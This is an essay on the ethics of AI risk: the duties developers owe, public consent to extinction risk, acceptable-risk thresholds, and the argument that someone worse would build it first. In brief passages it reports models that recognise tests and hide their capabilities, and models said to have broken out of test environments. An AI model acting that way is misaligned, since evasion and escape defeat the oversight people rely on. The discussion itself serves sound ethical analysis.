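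The principle works badly when the polluters are gone or when there are too many of them. Miller points out that most of the people responsible for early greenhouse gas emissions are dead, and a small AI lab can go bankrupt. In *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, Iwaki describes a "disentanglement problem" in complex systems, where it is next to impossible to tell how much each participant has contributed to the harm. AI has this problem too, since chip makers, cloud companies and thousands of published researchers all help to develop it. But the problem is milder for AI than for the climate, because billions of people burn fuel while only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and each decides when to train and release its own.

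### Power and knowledge

For humanitarian disasters, Miller agrees with the philosopher Michael Walzer's maxim "who can, should". Whoever is able to remove a danger has a duty to do so, even if they had no part in creating it. In the example, this duty falls on the rich lab, which has the money, the engineers and the model itself. It could also fall on a government or a cloud provider that could cut off the model's computers.

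Williams (2018), in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, thinks capacity alone is too weak a basis for obligation. It ignores the burden on the helper, and it assigns duties to people who saved their resources while excusing those who wasted them. With AI, this could reward companies for neglecting safety. A company that has built a team of two hundred safety researchers can do a lot about a new danger, so it would owe a lot, while a rival that never hired any could claim that it was unable to help. The obvious fix is to base a company's obligations on the abilities it would have had if it had prepared properly.

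Miller notes that the ordinary duty of rescue applies only when the rescuer can help without unreasonable risk or sacrifice, and that a bystander need not jump into a fast river. If the rich lab were only a bystander, it might fairly refuse to spend $40 million. But it built and released the model, so it is more like someone who pushed a child into the river and has less excuse for not going in. A developer that helped to create a danger therefore has to accept much greater sacrifices than a company that merely happens to be able to help.

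Knowledge also creates a less demanding duty to warn people. This duty is strongest for the academic, because nobody else can explain the flaw. She shouldn't post the nonsense words online, because the first people to use them might intend harm. She should tell both labs and give them some time to fix the flaw, as researchers who find security flaws in ordinary software usually do. Once the labs know everything she knows, most of the work is theirs, though she may have to go public if they do nothing.

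If developers only had to warn people about the problems they knew of, they could easily avoid that duty by not testing their models. So a duty to warn has to come with a duty to look for problems. The duty to look falls much more on developers than on outsiders, who often can't get the access needed to examine a model.

### Promises and profits

A promise binds only the person who made it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. It broke up the team doing this work less than a year later. The announcement gave Google and Anthropic no duty to do the same, but researchers who joined OpenAI because of it had a complaint against OpenAI that they could not have made against anyone else.

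The person who receives a promise can normally release you from it, as when a friend tells you she no longer needs a lift to the airport. This is harder when the promise is to the whole world. OpenAI's 2018 charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but OpenAI can't ask humanity to release it, so in practice it would decide for itself when the promise no longer applied. A developer can also avoid this kind of duty by promising nothing. If promises were the only reason developers owed more than other people, the most careless company would owe the least, so promises are better understood as adding to duties that developers already have.

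Profit is probably the weakest ground. Shareholders, chip makers and students who want help with an essay all gain from AI, and it would be odd to hold them all responsible for its dangers. A developer that loses money would also owe nothing on this ground. Iwaki cites a narrower principle from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argued that rich countries should carry environmental burdens at least to the extent of the unfair advantage they took in the past. That principle fits a developer that saves $5 million by skipping safety tests. It saved that money by leaving its users exposed, so it owes at least that much towards making them safe. If it earned its money honestly from a sound product, the profit mostly shows that it can afford to help, which is the argument from capacity.

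### When the grounds disagree

Taken separately, the grounds for obligation give the small lab, the rich lab and the academic different duties. The small lab created the flaw and promised to fix it but can't afford to, while the rich lab has the money. The academic understands the problem best but has no control over either lab.

Miller refused to rank the connections. Brooks explains in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* that Miller thought "there is no algorithm" and that we have to rely on our intuitions about which connection is stronger. This is honest but gives little guidance in an emergency. *On the Duty to Reconstruct After War* (2016) points to James Pattison, who puts capacity first because protecting people is more urgent than the concerns behind the other grounds. In *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, Brooks (2011) reformulated Miller's theory into a two-tier procedure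 that first identifies who is able to help and then chooses among them by their other connections to the problem.

Brooks's procedure gets the model fixed, but it may free the small lab of responsibility. Brooks himself had made a similar complaint about Miller in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, that states which cause suffering may end up with no duty to remedy it. Williams illustrates the difficulty with a burning building that has people trapped inside. You would send in a trained fireman first, and after him the strongest person present. If you learned that one of the bystanders had started the fire, you would want to send that person in first, but she might use a wheelchair and be unable to carry out the rescue.

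She can't carry anyone out, but she can say where the fire started and who is on the second floor, and she can pay for the damage later. So one person can do the work while another pays for it. According to *A special responsibility to protect*, Britain and Australia had a special responsibility towards Iraqis in 2014 because of their part in the 2003 invasion, even if they had no special ability to help. Similarly, the small lab should warn everyone who downloaded its method, hand over its records and contribute what it can of its $3 million. The rich lab should retrain the model without waiting for an agreement about who pays.

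The example artificially separates grounds that usually occur together. A frontier developer usually makes the dangerous system, controls it, knows it better than outsiders do, has made public promises about it and hopes to profit from it. Nearly all the grounds therefore apply to the same company, and nobody has to rank them. Miller warns that people often accept a principle of fairness because it blames the party they already wanted to blame, as he thought had happened with rich countries and the climate. But someone who rejects the profit principle and doubts the value of promises to humanity still has three other reasons to think that the company owes more.

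### What physicists thought they owed

Scientists had a version of this dispute after Hiroshima. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948 that scientists have no special responsibility for how people use their discoveries. He compared scientists to iron miners, whom nobody expects to keep their metal out of an enemy's weapons. To guarantee that people used his work only for good, Bridgman would have to spend his life predicting its uses and lobbying in Washington against the bad ones, and he had no talent for either. He thought society could control the applications without forcing scientists into a job that didn't suit them.

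In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto on the danger of hydrogen bombs, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The eleven signatories called on scientists to meet and assess the danger, and reported that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". They treated knowledge as a reason to speak up. Yet Bridgman was one of the eleven. He may have changed his mind, or he may have seen no conflict, since the signatories also wrote that they were speaking as human beings.

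Joseph Rotblat, another signatory, had joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left late in 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up. Leaving ended his contribution to the bomb but made no use of what he knew about it. He went on to help found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and later argued that young scientists should take an oath like the one doctors take.

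The philosopher Heather Douglas gave a good answer to Bridgman in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003). Everyone has a duty not to be reckless, which means knowingly running an unreasonable risk, or negligent, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Scientists could be exempt only if knowledge mattered more than everything else, or if somebody else took over the duty for them. Hardly anyone thinks knowledge matters that much, since we don't let researchers experiment on people against their will. And nobody else could take over the duty without watching the research closely, because the scientists are often the first to see what it could lead to. So they can either think about the consequences themselves or give up some of their freedom to people who will.

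Douglas asked scientists to foresee only what other competent people in their field could have foreseen at the time, which answers most of Bridgman's worry about having to become a fortune-teller. This standard also means that the duty is an ordinary one that demands more of experts, much as the ordinary duty to drive carefully demands more of someone driving a petrol tanker.

This standard leaves frontier AI developers with few excuses. An academic who publishes a small improvement in how models handle long documents may have no idea what it will lead to, but a chief executive who has publicly listed loss of control and bioterrorism among the risks can't later call them unforeseeable. Douglas's choice between responsibility and freedom also applies here. A company that wants to do its research without outside inspectors has to inspect that research properly itself.

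### Too many hands

Hundreds or thousands of people build a frontier model. Some collect data, others design the training, and others decide when to release it. If the model causes a disaster, each can truthfully say that it would have happened without them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. It can lead to what philosophers call a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps* defines this as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow us to assign and how much people strongly feel somebody ought to have.

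*Excuses, Excuses*, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, is about the moral agency of AI developers, and its title suits much of the reasoning people use to leave responsibility to others. Rotblat recalled that most of his colleagues at Los Alamos were content to let others decide how to use their work. They were like bystanders around a man who needs help in the street. The presence of others explains why nobody helps him, but it doesn't show that they have no duty to help.

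People also tend to notice how many people contributed only when something has gone wrong. Miller argues that someone who works hard in a team deserves part of the credit if the team produces something good, and shares the responsibility if it harms other people. An engineer who puts a famous model on her CV and accepts a bonus for it has already agreed that her contribution counted. Her share may be small, but small shares add up, and Adams thinks that in many cases we should recognise the ownership of risks as widely shared.

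The reply is stronger against duties that require someone to understand the whole project. The person who cleans the data can't be expected to assess the danger of the finished model. In *Who ought to look towards the horizon*, Politi notes that many new science policies define social responsibility partly as thinking ahead about the effects of research, which raises the question of who should do it. A company can answer that for itself by giving named people the job, the time to do it, and the authority to delay a release.

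### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from around the world who is most responsible for addressing 24 risks from AI. The experts also rated how severe and likely each risk is, and who is most vulnerable to it. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers.

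They gave the highest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues worry that this mismatch gives the responsible parties poor incentives, as when a factory's owner lives upwind of its smoke.

The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments carried on as usual. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, their average estimate was 21.5%. "Catastrophe" included more than a million deaths, but also a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single large hurricane can cause. Even with pragmatic safety measures, they still put five risks above 10%.

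The study is good evidence of what people in the field expect of developers, but weaker evidence of what developers morally owe. Experts on AI needn't be experts on ethics, and Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by combining who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. An expert who gave developers a high score might have meant only that nobody else can fix the models. Governments also scored high, which is a reason for developers not to act as the public's sole guardian and for governments not to leave the job to the companies.

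### Duties that come with size

Legislators, like Miller's policeman, can tell particular parties to act. The European Union and California have given extra duties to the developers of the largest models.

| Law | What triggers the duties | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack |
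| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally |

The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train falls under the European rule but not the Californian one. The European threshold is also more flexible, since exceeding it creates only a presumption that the model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of what it can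 do or how many people use it.

The triggers correspond roughly to the moral grounds. Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a system is, and revenue measures the ability to pay for precautions. California demands a safety framework only from companies that exceed both thresholds, which spares small companies a burden they might not manage. But a start-up that has raised $5 billion and sold nothing would also be exempt, even if its model were the most dangerous in the world. Cash reserves would be a better test of what a company can afford.

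Neither law has a threshold for knowledge or promises. But California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which turns some of their promises into legal duties. This could lead companies to promise as little as they can.

### What makers may owe the systems

Developers might also have duties to the AI systems themselves, if those systems can suffer or have other interests. Nobody knows whether any current system can. Saeri and colleagues included AI welfare among their 24 risks, but their scale of harms had no category for harm to an AI, and the experts found this risk difficult to rate.

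If a system could suffer, its developers would have an unusually strong connection to it, because they would have caused it to exist, chosen much of its character and kept nearly complete control over what happens to it. Parents can't excuse cruelty to a child by pointing out that they gave it life, and a developer controls far more about an AI than parents do about a child. This counts against the objection that an AI has no complaint as long as its life is worth living, since it would otherwise never have existed.

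In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that these duties could conflict with the duty to keep people safe. They imagine Emma, a conscious computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers want to be sure she shares human values. The makers trick her into believing she has escaped into the real world, to see what she will do. When she makes a bad choice, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They also cause her stress and fear whenever she has a forbidden thought, until she stops having it. Each of these acts would be a serious wrong if done to a human, and several resemble methods that developers already use, or might soon use, on systems that may feel nothing.

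Bradley and Saad think there is a strong presumption against creating beings like Emma until we know how to make them safe without mistreating them. They think developers should wait, not skip the tests and release an Emma whose values nobody has checked. This advice is easiest to follow before a system exists. Once a company has built a system that might be both conscious and dangerous, it may owe it to the public to run tests that would wrong the system.

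## May a developer put everyone at risk without their consent?

A developer could test its models carefully, repair their flaws and keep all its promises, and still expose billions of people to a risk of death that they never agreed to. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the annoyed driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so of course you refuse.

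Häggström then compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025. Nobody knew the probability of disaster in Altman's case, there was far more to gain and to lose, and Altman had not asked the people he might endanger, as the driver had asked his passengers. Häggström thinks all three differences mean that Altman had to be even more careful than the driver.

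I'm less sure about the gains. Suppose you are bleeding heavily and the only hospital is across the bridge. A 1% risk now looks reasonable, and you might well tell the driver to go. Developers who hope to cure most major diseases presumably see themselves as this driver. But the driver should still ask all the passengers, and those who aren't bleeding might refuse.

The world's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 doesn't show that the decision to release it was right, any more than getting home safely shows that a drunk driver was right to drive.

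### The Trinity test

Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues found this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, added that more research was needed, and released the model.

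In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's safety teams for three years, takes a more favourable view of the physicists. He believes the calculations had settled the matter beyond reasonable doubt before the test. He would have opposed the test if the evidence had been much weaker, and he thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high. The Konopinski report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so its last sentence is weak evidence of what the physicists believed beforehand.

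Even if Saunders is right about the evidence, a small group made the decision for everyone, and most of Congress didn't know the project existed. AI developers also can't make calculations like the physicists' because no theory of AI allows such precise estimates.

### How much risk is too much?

The limit on acceptable risk can't be zero. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of leading to global catastrophe, and he wouldn't object to a model with a 10^-30 chance of ending civilisation.

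With 8 billion people alive, even a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone comes to 8,000 expected deaths (8,000,000,000 × 0.000001), meaning the average number if you could run the same gamble many times. Häggström thinks this should weigh heavily, but he doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can give absurd results. Some estimates of how many people might live in the far future are so large that even a 10^-30 risk would come to trillions of expected deaths, which would rule out everyday acts such as crossing the street.

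The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI could save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a number, but says his own parameter is far below the present risk, which he puts at 10% or more.

A company that applied the 2% limit to each new model separately would be making a serious mistake. If 35 models each carry an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all is 0.98^35, or about 49%, so extinction is slightly more likely than not. To keep the total at 2%, each model's risk would have to be about one in 1,700. The total would be lower if the risks were positively correlated. For example, if one hidden fact about AI makes either all the models dangerous or none of them, surviving the first few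 is evidence that the rest are safe. But each company would still have to count the risks its rivals are taking, and Aaronson's 2% is only the risk that he himself would accept.

### Why everyone can't have a veto

Doctors need a patient's informed consent, meaning that the patient understands the risks and agrees to them. This works because a patient who refuses an operation doesn't prevent anyone else from having it. A dangerous AI would put everyone at risk, including people who refused. If its developer needed everyone's consent and one person in a million refused, each of those 8,000 people could stop the project.

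The same rule would forbid nearly every airport, dam and power station, since each puts people at risk who haven't agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose 2006 article Häggström discusses, thought that a weaker rule wouldn't count as informed consent, because individuals couldn't opt out.

One person's refusal can't always stop a project, but developers shouldn't simply ignore it either. A city can build a tram line even if some residents object, but it holds hearings, compensates people for damage, and has a council that voters can remove. A private company couldn't dig up the same street just because it was sure that everyone would like trams.

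### Consent by vote

Häggström instead proposes collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he later asked for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Under this test, a developer could sell a system with ordinary risks under ordinary laws, but couldn't build one that it thought might kill everyone until the public agreed.

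No institution can hold a world vote, and Americans, who are about 4% of humanity, can't consent for the rest. Saunders makes the more practical request that developers seek authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. A developer would inform the legislature, consult people in other countries and find out what the public thinks, all of which it could start doing now. At the very least, it would give a say to people who have no money or power at stake.

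Polls suggest that American developers don't have the public's consent even at home. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, though only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

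People are more divided when making AI safer could mean falling behind other countries. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. But in a Politico poll that month, 43% would accept falling behind to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency.

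These are quick answers to general questions, and the September polls followed a week of frightening headlines, so the results aren't equivalent to a vote for a ban. But a developer that needs the public's agreement can't cite them as evidence of it, especially when 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### A fair share of the risk

Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it. Most of us accept this because pedestrians also drive, or at least take buses and eat food that came by lorry. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), Hansson proposed that you may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. This test depends on what people get, so it doesn't require a vote.

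Suppose a woman can expect to live another 40 years, and an AI has a 10% chance of killing her now. To keep her life expectancy from falling, the AI must add about 4.4 years to her life if it doesn't kill her (0.9 × 44.4 ≈ 40). The table shows the same calculation for other risks.

| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Extra life she needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 21 minutes |
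| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 15 days |
| 2% | 160 million | 10 months |
| 10% | 800 million | 4.4 years |
| 25% | 2 billion | 13.3 years |

One good new drug could justify the smallest of these risks, but the largest would probably require a way to slow ageing. A child with 70 years ahead of her would need a larger benefit than the table shows to justify the same risk, and an old man would need a smaller one.

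But a risk that breaks even overall can still be unfair. A shareholder in the AI company might become a billionaire, while a farmer in Malawi runs the same risk of death and may never be able to afford the new medicines. The farmer also doesn't endanger the shareholder in return. So this test would let a developer impose a small risk, provided it shared the benefits widely enough for the farmer to expect a net benefit too.

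### Could anyone reasonably object?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued for a form of contractualism in which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. Under this view, we compare people's objections one at a time, so giving a million people a slightly better chatbot can't add up to a good enough reason for killing one person.

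Many contractualists look at the risk each person faces beforehand, and at how much reducing it would burden others. If they considered only the objections of the people who are eventually killed, they would have to ban air travel, because planes sometimes crash into people on the ground. Suppose a developer could halve a 2% risk of extinction by testing for six more months. If it skipped the tests, nearly everyone could reasonably object, and lost revenue would be a weak justification. It would be hard to object if the developer had taken every sensible precaution and the remaining risk was one in a billion.

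The best objection to waiting is one that a dying person could make. Suppose that a woman will live only if the AI arrives now, and that a delay would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. Waiting takes away her 90% chance of survival, while going ahead lowers a healthy man's chance by only five percentage points. If the developer should give priority to the person with the larger individual complaint, it should not wait.

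One reply is that her complaint would be that the developer failed to rescue her, while his would be that it put him in danger. Most people think his complaint is stronger, which is why a surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling man to save a patient. If that is right, her illness is a reason to work quickly but doesn't justify risking his life.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, extends the dying woman's argument to the whole world. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing. Bostrom therefore thinks building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

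His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. People also don't judge risks to their lives by expected years alone. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he allows for this, the best launch date moves somewhat later.

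Developers can also wait for safer methods. In Bostrom's basic timing model, which leaves out that reluctance, they should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, *r* is about 0.69 and the answer is 3.4%, which takes about two and a half years to reach. After that, ordinary deaths cost more than the extra safety is worth.

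In a more detailed version of the model, the best policy is often to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for a few months or years before full release, because researchers learn most from testing the actual system. A developer who cites Bostrom as a reason to hurry should therefore also plan to pause, unless the risk is already low.

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Surgeons need their patients' permission however good the odds are, and launching transformative AI would be like operating on everyone at once, including the healthy. Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from speed, and he thinks that giving priority to the worst off would justify an earlier launch. But the sick and the healthy can't consent for each other.

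Bostrom also considers only people who are already alive. He acknowledges this and adds that his results don't imply any particular policy. Häggström finds the disclaimer too convenient, because a policymaker might act on the numbers anyway.

### Can developers make the risk small?

Amodei rejects the comparison with rolling dice and argues that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he thinks a pause would let authoritarian states build it first.

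If he is right, asking whether a 10% risk is acceptable is partly the wrong question, because a careful developer might reduce it to 0.1%. The woman in the table would then need only 15 extra days of life instead of 4.4 years. That risk would be much easier to justify, but the people exposed to it still wouldn't have agreed to it. A developer that could have reduced the risk to 0.1% but stopped at 5% to save time can't blame a bad outcome on luck.

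Amodei's claim is also a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. Somebody has to decide whether it is good enough to act on.

### Who has to prove what?

Häggström thinks developers must show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they release it. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious or irreversible harm does not justify delaying precautions. Klotz adds that this puts the burden of proof on developers without banning their work.

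We make drug companies prove that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, even though some patients die waiting. This precedent counts against the objection, which Bostrom might raise, that doing nothing also kills people and so shouldn't win whenever the evidence is unclear. A drug company knows the most about its drug, can pay for the trials and hopes to profit. AI developers are in the same position, and the case for requiring proof from them is stronger because extinction, unlike the sale of a bad drug, can't be reversed.

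Expected deaths are also a reason for caution if waiting really makes AI safer. About 170,000 people die each day, so a year's delay would lose at most 62 million lives, and that assumes superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. This argument doesn't support a delay that makes nothing safer, so people who call for a delay should be able to say what it would achieve.

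Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence of safety a developer might offer, from mathematical proof at the top to "vibes" at the bottom. He doubts that anyone can prove an AI safe. A more realistic standard is a safety case, an argument, supported by tests and broadly accepted by the scientific community, that dangerous behaviour can't happen. Patching a single example of dangerous behaviour without understanding it isn't enough. Saunders also wants independent reviewers, and benefits that exceed the harms by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, in case the developer has miscalculated.

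Häggström doubts that today's tests can meet any such standard. Testers can't try every situation a model will encounter, and a clever model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. They also have to run the model inside the company before they know it is safe. If he is right, the burden of proof would in practice ban the most dangerous systems until someone invents better tests, whether or not Klotz intended this.

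That seems acceptable to me if the burden grows with the danger. Experience with models that millions of people already use is decent evidence about a slightly better one, but we have no such experience with an AI that can design its own successors.

### What insiders have said

Some people who do this work don't think the companies are close to proving it safe. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the company and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. That summer, both companies had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

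Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon's warning, thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's confidence that the risks can be made very small. According to GDN Online, Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about future ones that might improve themselves. His warning is therefore a much stronger reason to ask for consent before building those future models than to withdraw today's chatbots.

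Coxon and Hubinger seem sincere, though critics suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract favorable regulation. Coxon gave up his job. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling its future products a few weeks before it was expected to sell shares to the public, when such a statement could put off investors. Their estimates could still be wrong, and the few people who chose to speak may not represent the rest of the staff.

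Coxon also said that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately". If so, the public can't give informed consent, because it has heard a milder account of the risks than people give inside the companies.

Saunders describes a more direct obstacle. When he left OpenAI, the company used agreements under which departing employees could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised it. OpenAI took steps to undo this after it became public. Such agreements harm the public as well as the employees who sign them, because they discourage people who know the risks from warning everyone else.

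Saunders had already become uneasy when OpenAI was drafting its rules for dangerous models. The first draft didn't say whether the company would release a system in its "Critical" category, which included systems that could help cause millions of deaths. A senior executive asked whether there might be cases where the company would want to release one. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such a system unless it first reduced the risk. But the chief executive would decide whether the risk had been reduced enough, and could overrule the company's safety advisers.

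### Do utilitarians accept risks that the public would refuse?

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, blames the moral views of people at AI companies. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. If AIs could be far happier and far more numerous than people, a total utilitarian might accept a serious risk of human extinction to create them, which most people would find appalling.

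The evidence that people at AI companies actually think this way is thin. The researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and another 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates for the whole profession, not for the people who decide when to release a model. The commentary also points to two marriages and a shared house that connect senior people at Anthropic with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These ties don't show how much risk those people would accept. The commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

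Utilitarianism can also recommend great caution. Bostrom notes that if you count future generations, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. He got the 97% figure by considering only people alive today. This doesn't fully answer the charge, because a utilitarian might count happy AIs among the future generations and not mind much if there were no humans among them. Someone could test the charge properly by asking the staff of AI companies and a random sample of the public what risk of extinction they would accept, and why.

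People can also accept enormous risks without holding any unusual moral theory. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more risk. For example, a 60-year-old chief executive who hopes that AI will let him live to 1,000 has a strong motive to hurry.

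## Does it excuse a developer that someone worse would build it first?

Some people who build AI think the risk is too high for benefits such as new medicines to justify. They defend their work by saying that others will build transformative AI anyway, and that everyone will be in more danger if careful people leave the job to careless ones. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, held roughly this view. He thought the technology had at least a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that its medical and economic benefits didn't currently justify that risk. The only good reason he could see for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might build it instead.

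This lesser-evil argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build transformative AI whether or not we do.
2. Everyone will be in less danger if we take part than if we stay out.
3. You may do something dangerous if the people it endangers would be in more danger if you didn't.
4. So we may build transformative AI.

The third premise is plausible in simple cases. Suppose a drunk man is about to drive a lorry full of explosives through a town. You can't stop the lorry, but you can get him to let you drive. Driving explosives past people's houses is normally wrong, but here you should do it.

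If the argument is sound, careful developers have a privilege that careless ones lack, just as a sober driver may take the wheel from a drunk one but not the reverse. Anthropic could be free to train a model that it would be wrong for a more reckless company to train. But Anthropic would be granting itself this exemption, since no public body has checked whether it is more careful than its rivals. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, sees the same self-granted exemption in the company's ordinary conduct. He thinks its belief in its own commitment to safety gives it "license" to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the American government.

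### The race to the top

Amodei believes that Anthropic makes the world safer mainly through its effect on other companies. In the second part of his essay on pacing the frontier, he calls this the "Race to the Top" and insists that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that its rivals can copy, and it shares its analyses of the risks to help the public oversee the industry. It also competes for staff by behaving responsibly. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a good practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

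This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but at least one critic accepts part of it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Amodei admits that although a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it leads, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a reason not to lead. He argues that by leading, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that it could still encourage some of the safety improvements from second place.

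A lead might also give a developer more time. CA23 believes that Anthropic really plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then stop and use its lead for alignment research. But CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If research halved the risk every year, a month of it would reduce a 20% risk only to about 18.9%.

### What one more competitor does to the risk

Suppose a company is going to build transformative AI first, with a 20% risk of killing everyone, and a newcomer could build it with a 10% risk. If the newcomer enters, each company has an even chance of being first, and the first system built determines what happens to the world. The average risk then falls from 20% to 15% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20%), which means 400 million fewer expected deaths.

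But the newcomer gives its rival a reason to hurry, and has to hurry itself. If the extra competition multiplies both risks by 1.5, the newcomer's rises to 15% and the rival's to 30%, which raises the average to 22.5%. The newcomer is still half as dangerous as the rival, but its entry has added 200 million expected deaths.

The break-even multiplier is 20/15, or 4/3, so the newcomer does good only if competition raises the risks by less than a third. In general, if the newcomer has a probability *p* of being first, and the risks are *c* for the newcomer and *r* for the rival, the break-even multiplier is

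*r* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

| Newcomer's chance of being first | Average risk before any extra hurry | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17.5% | 1.14 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.33 |
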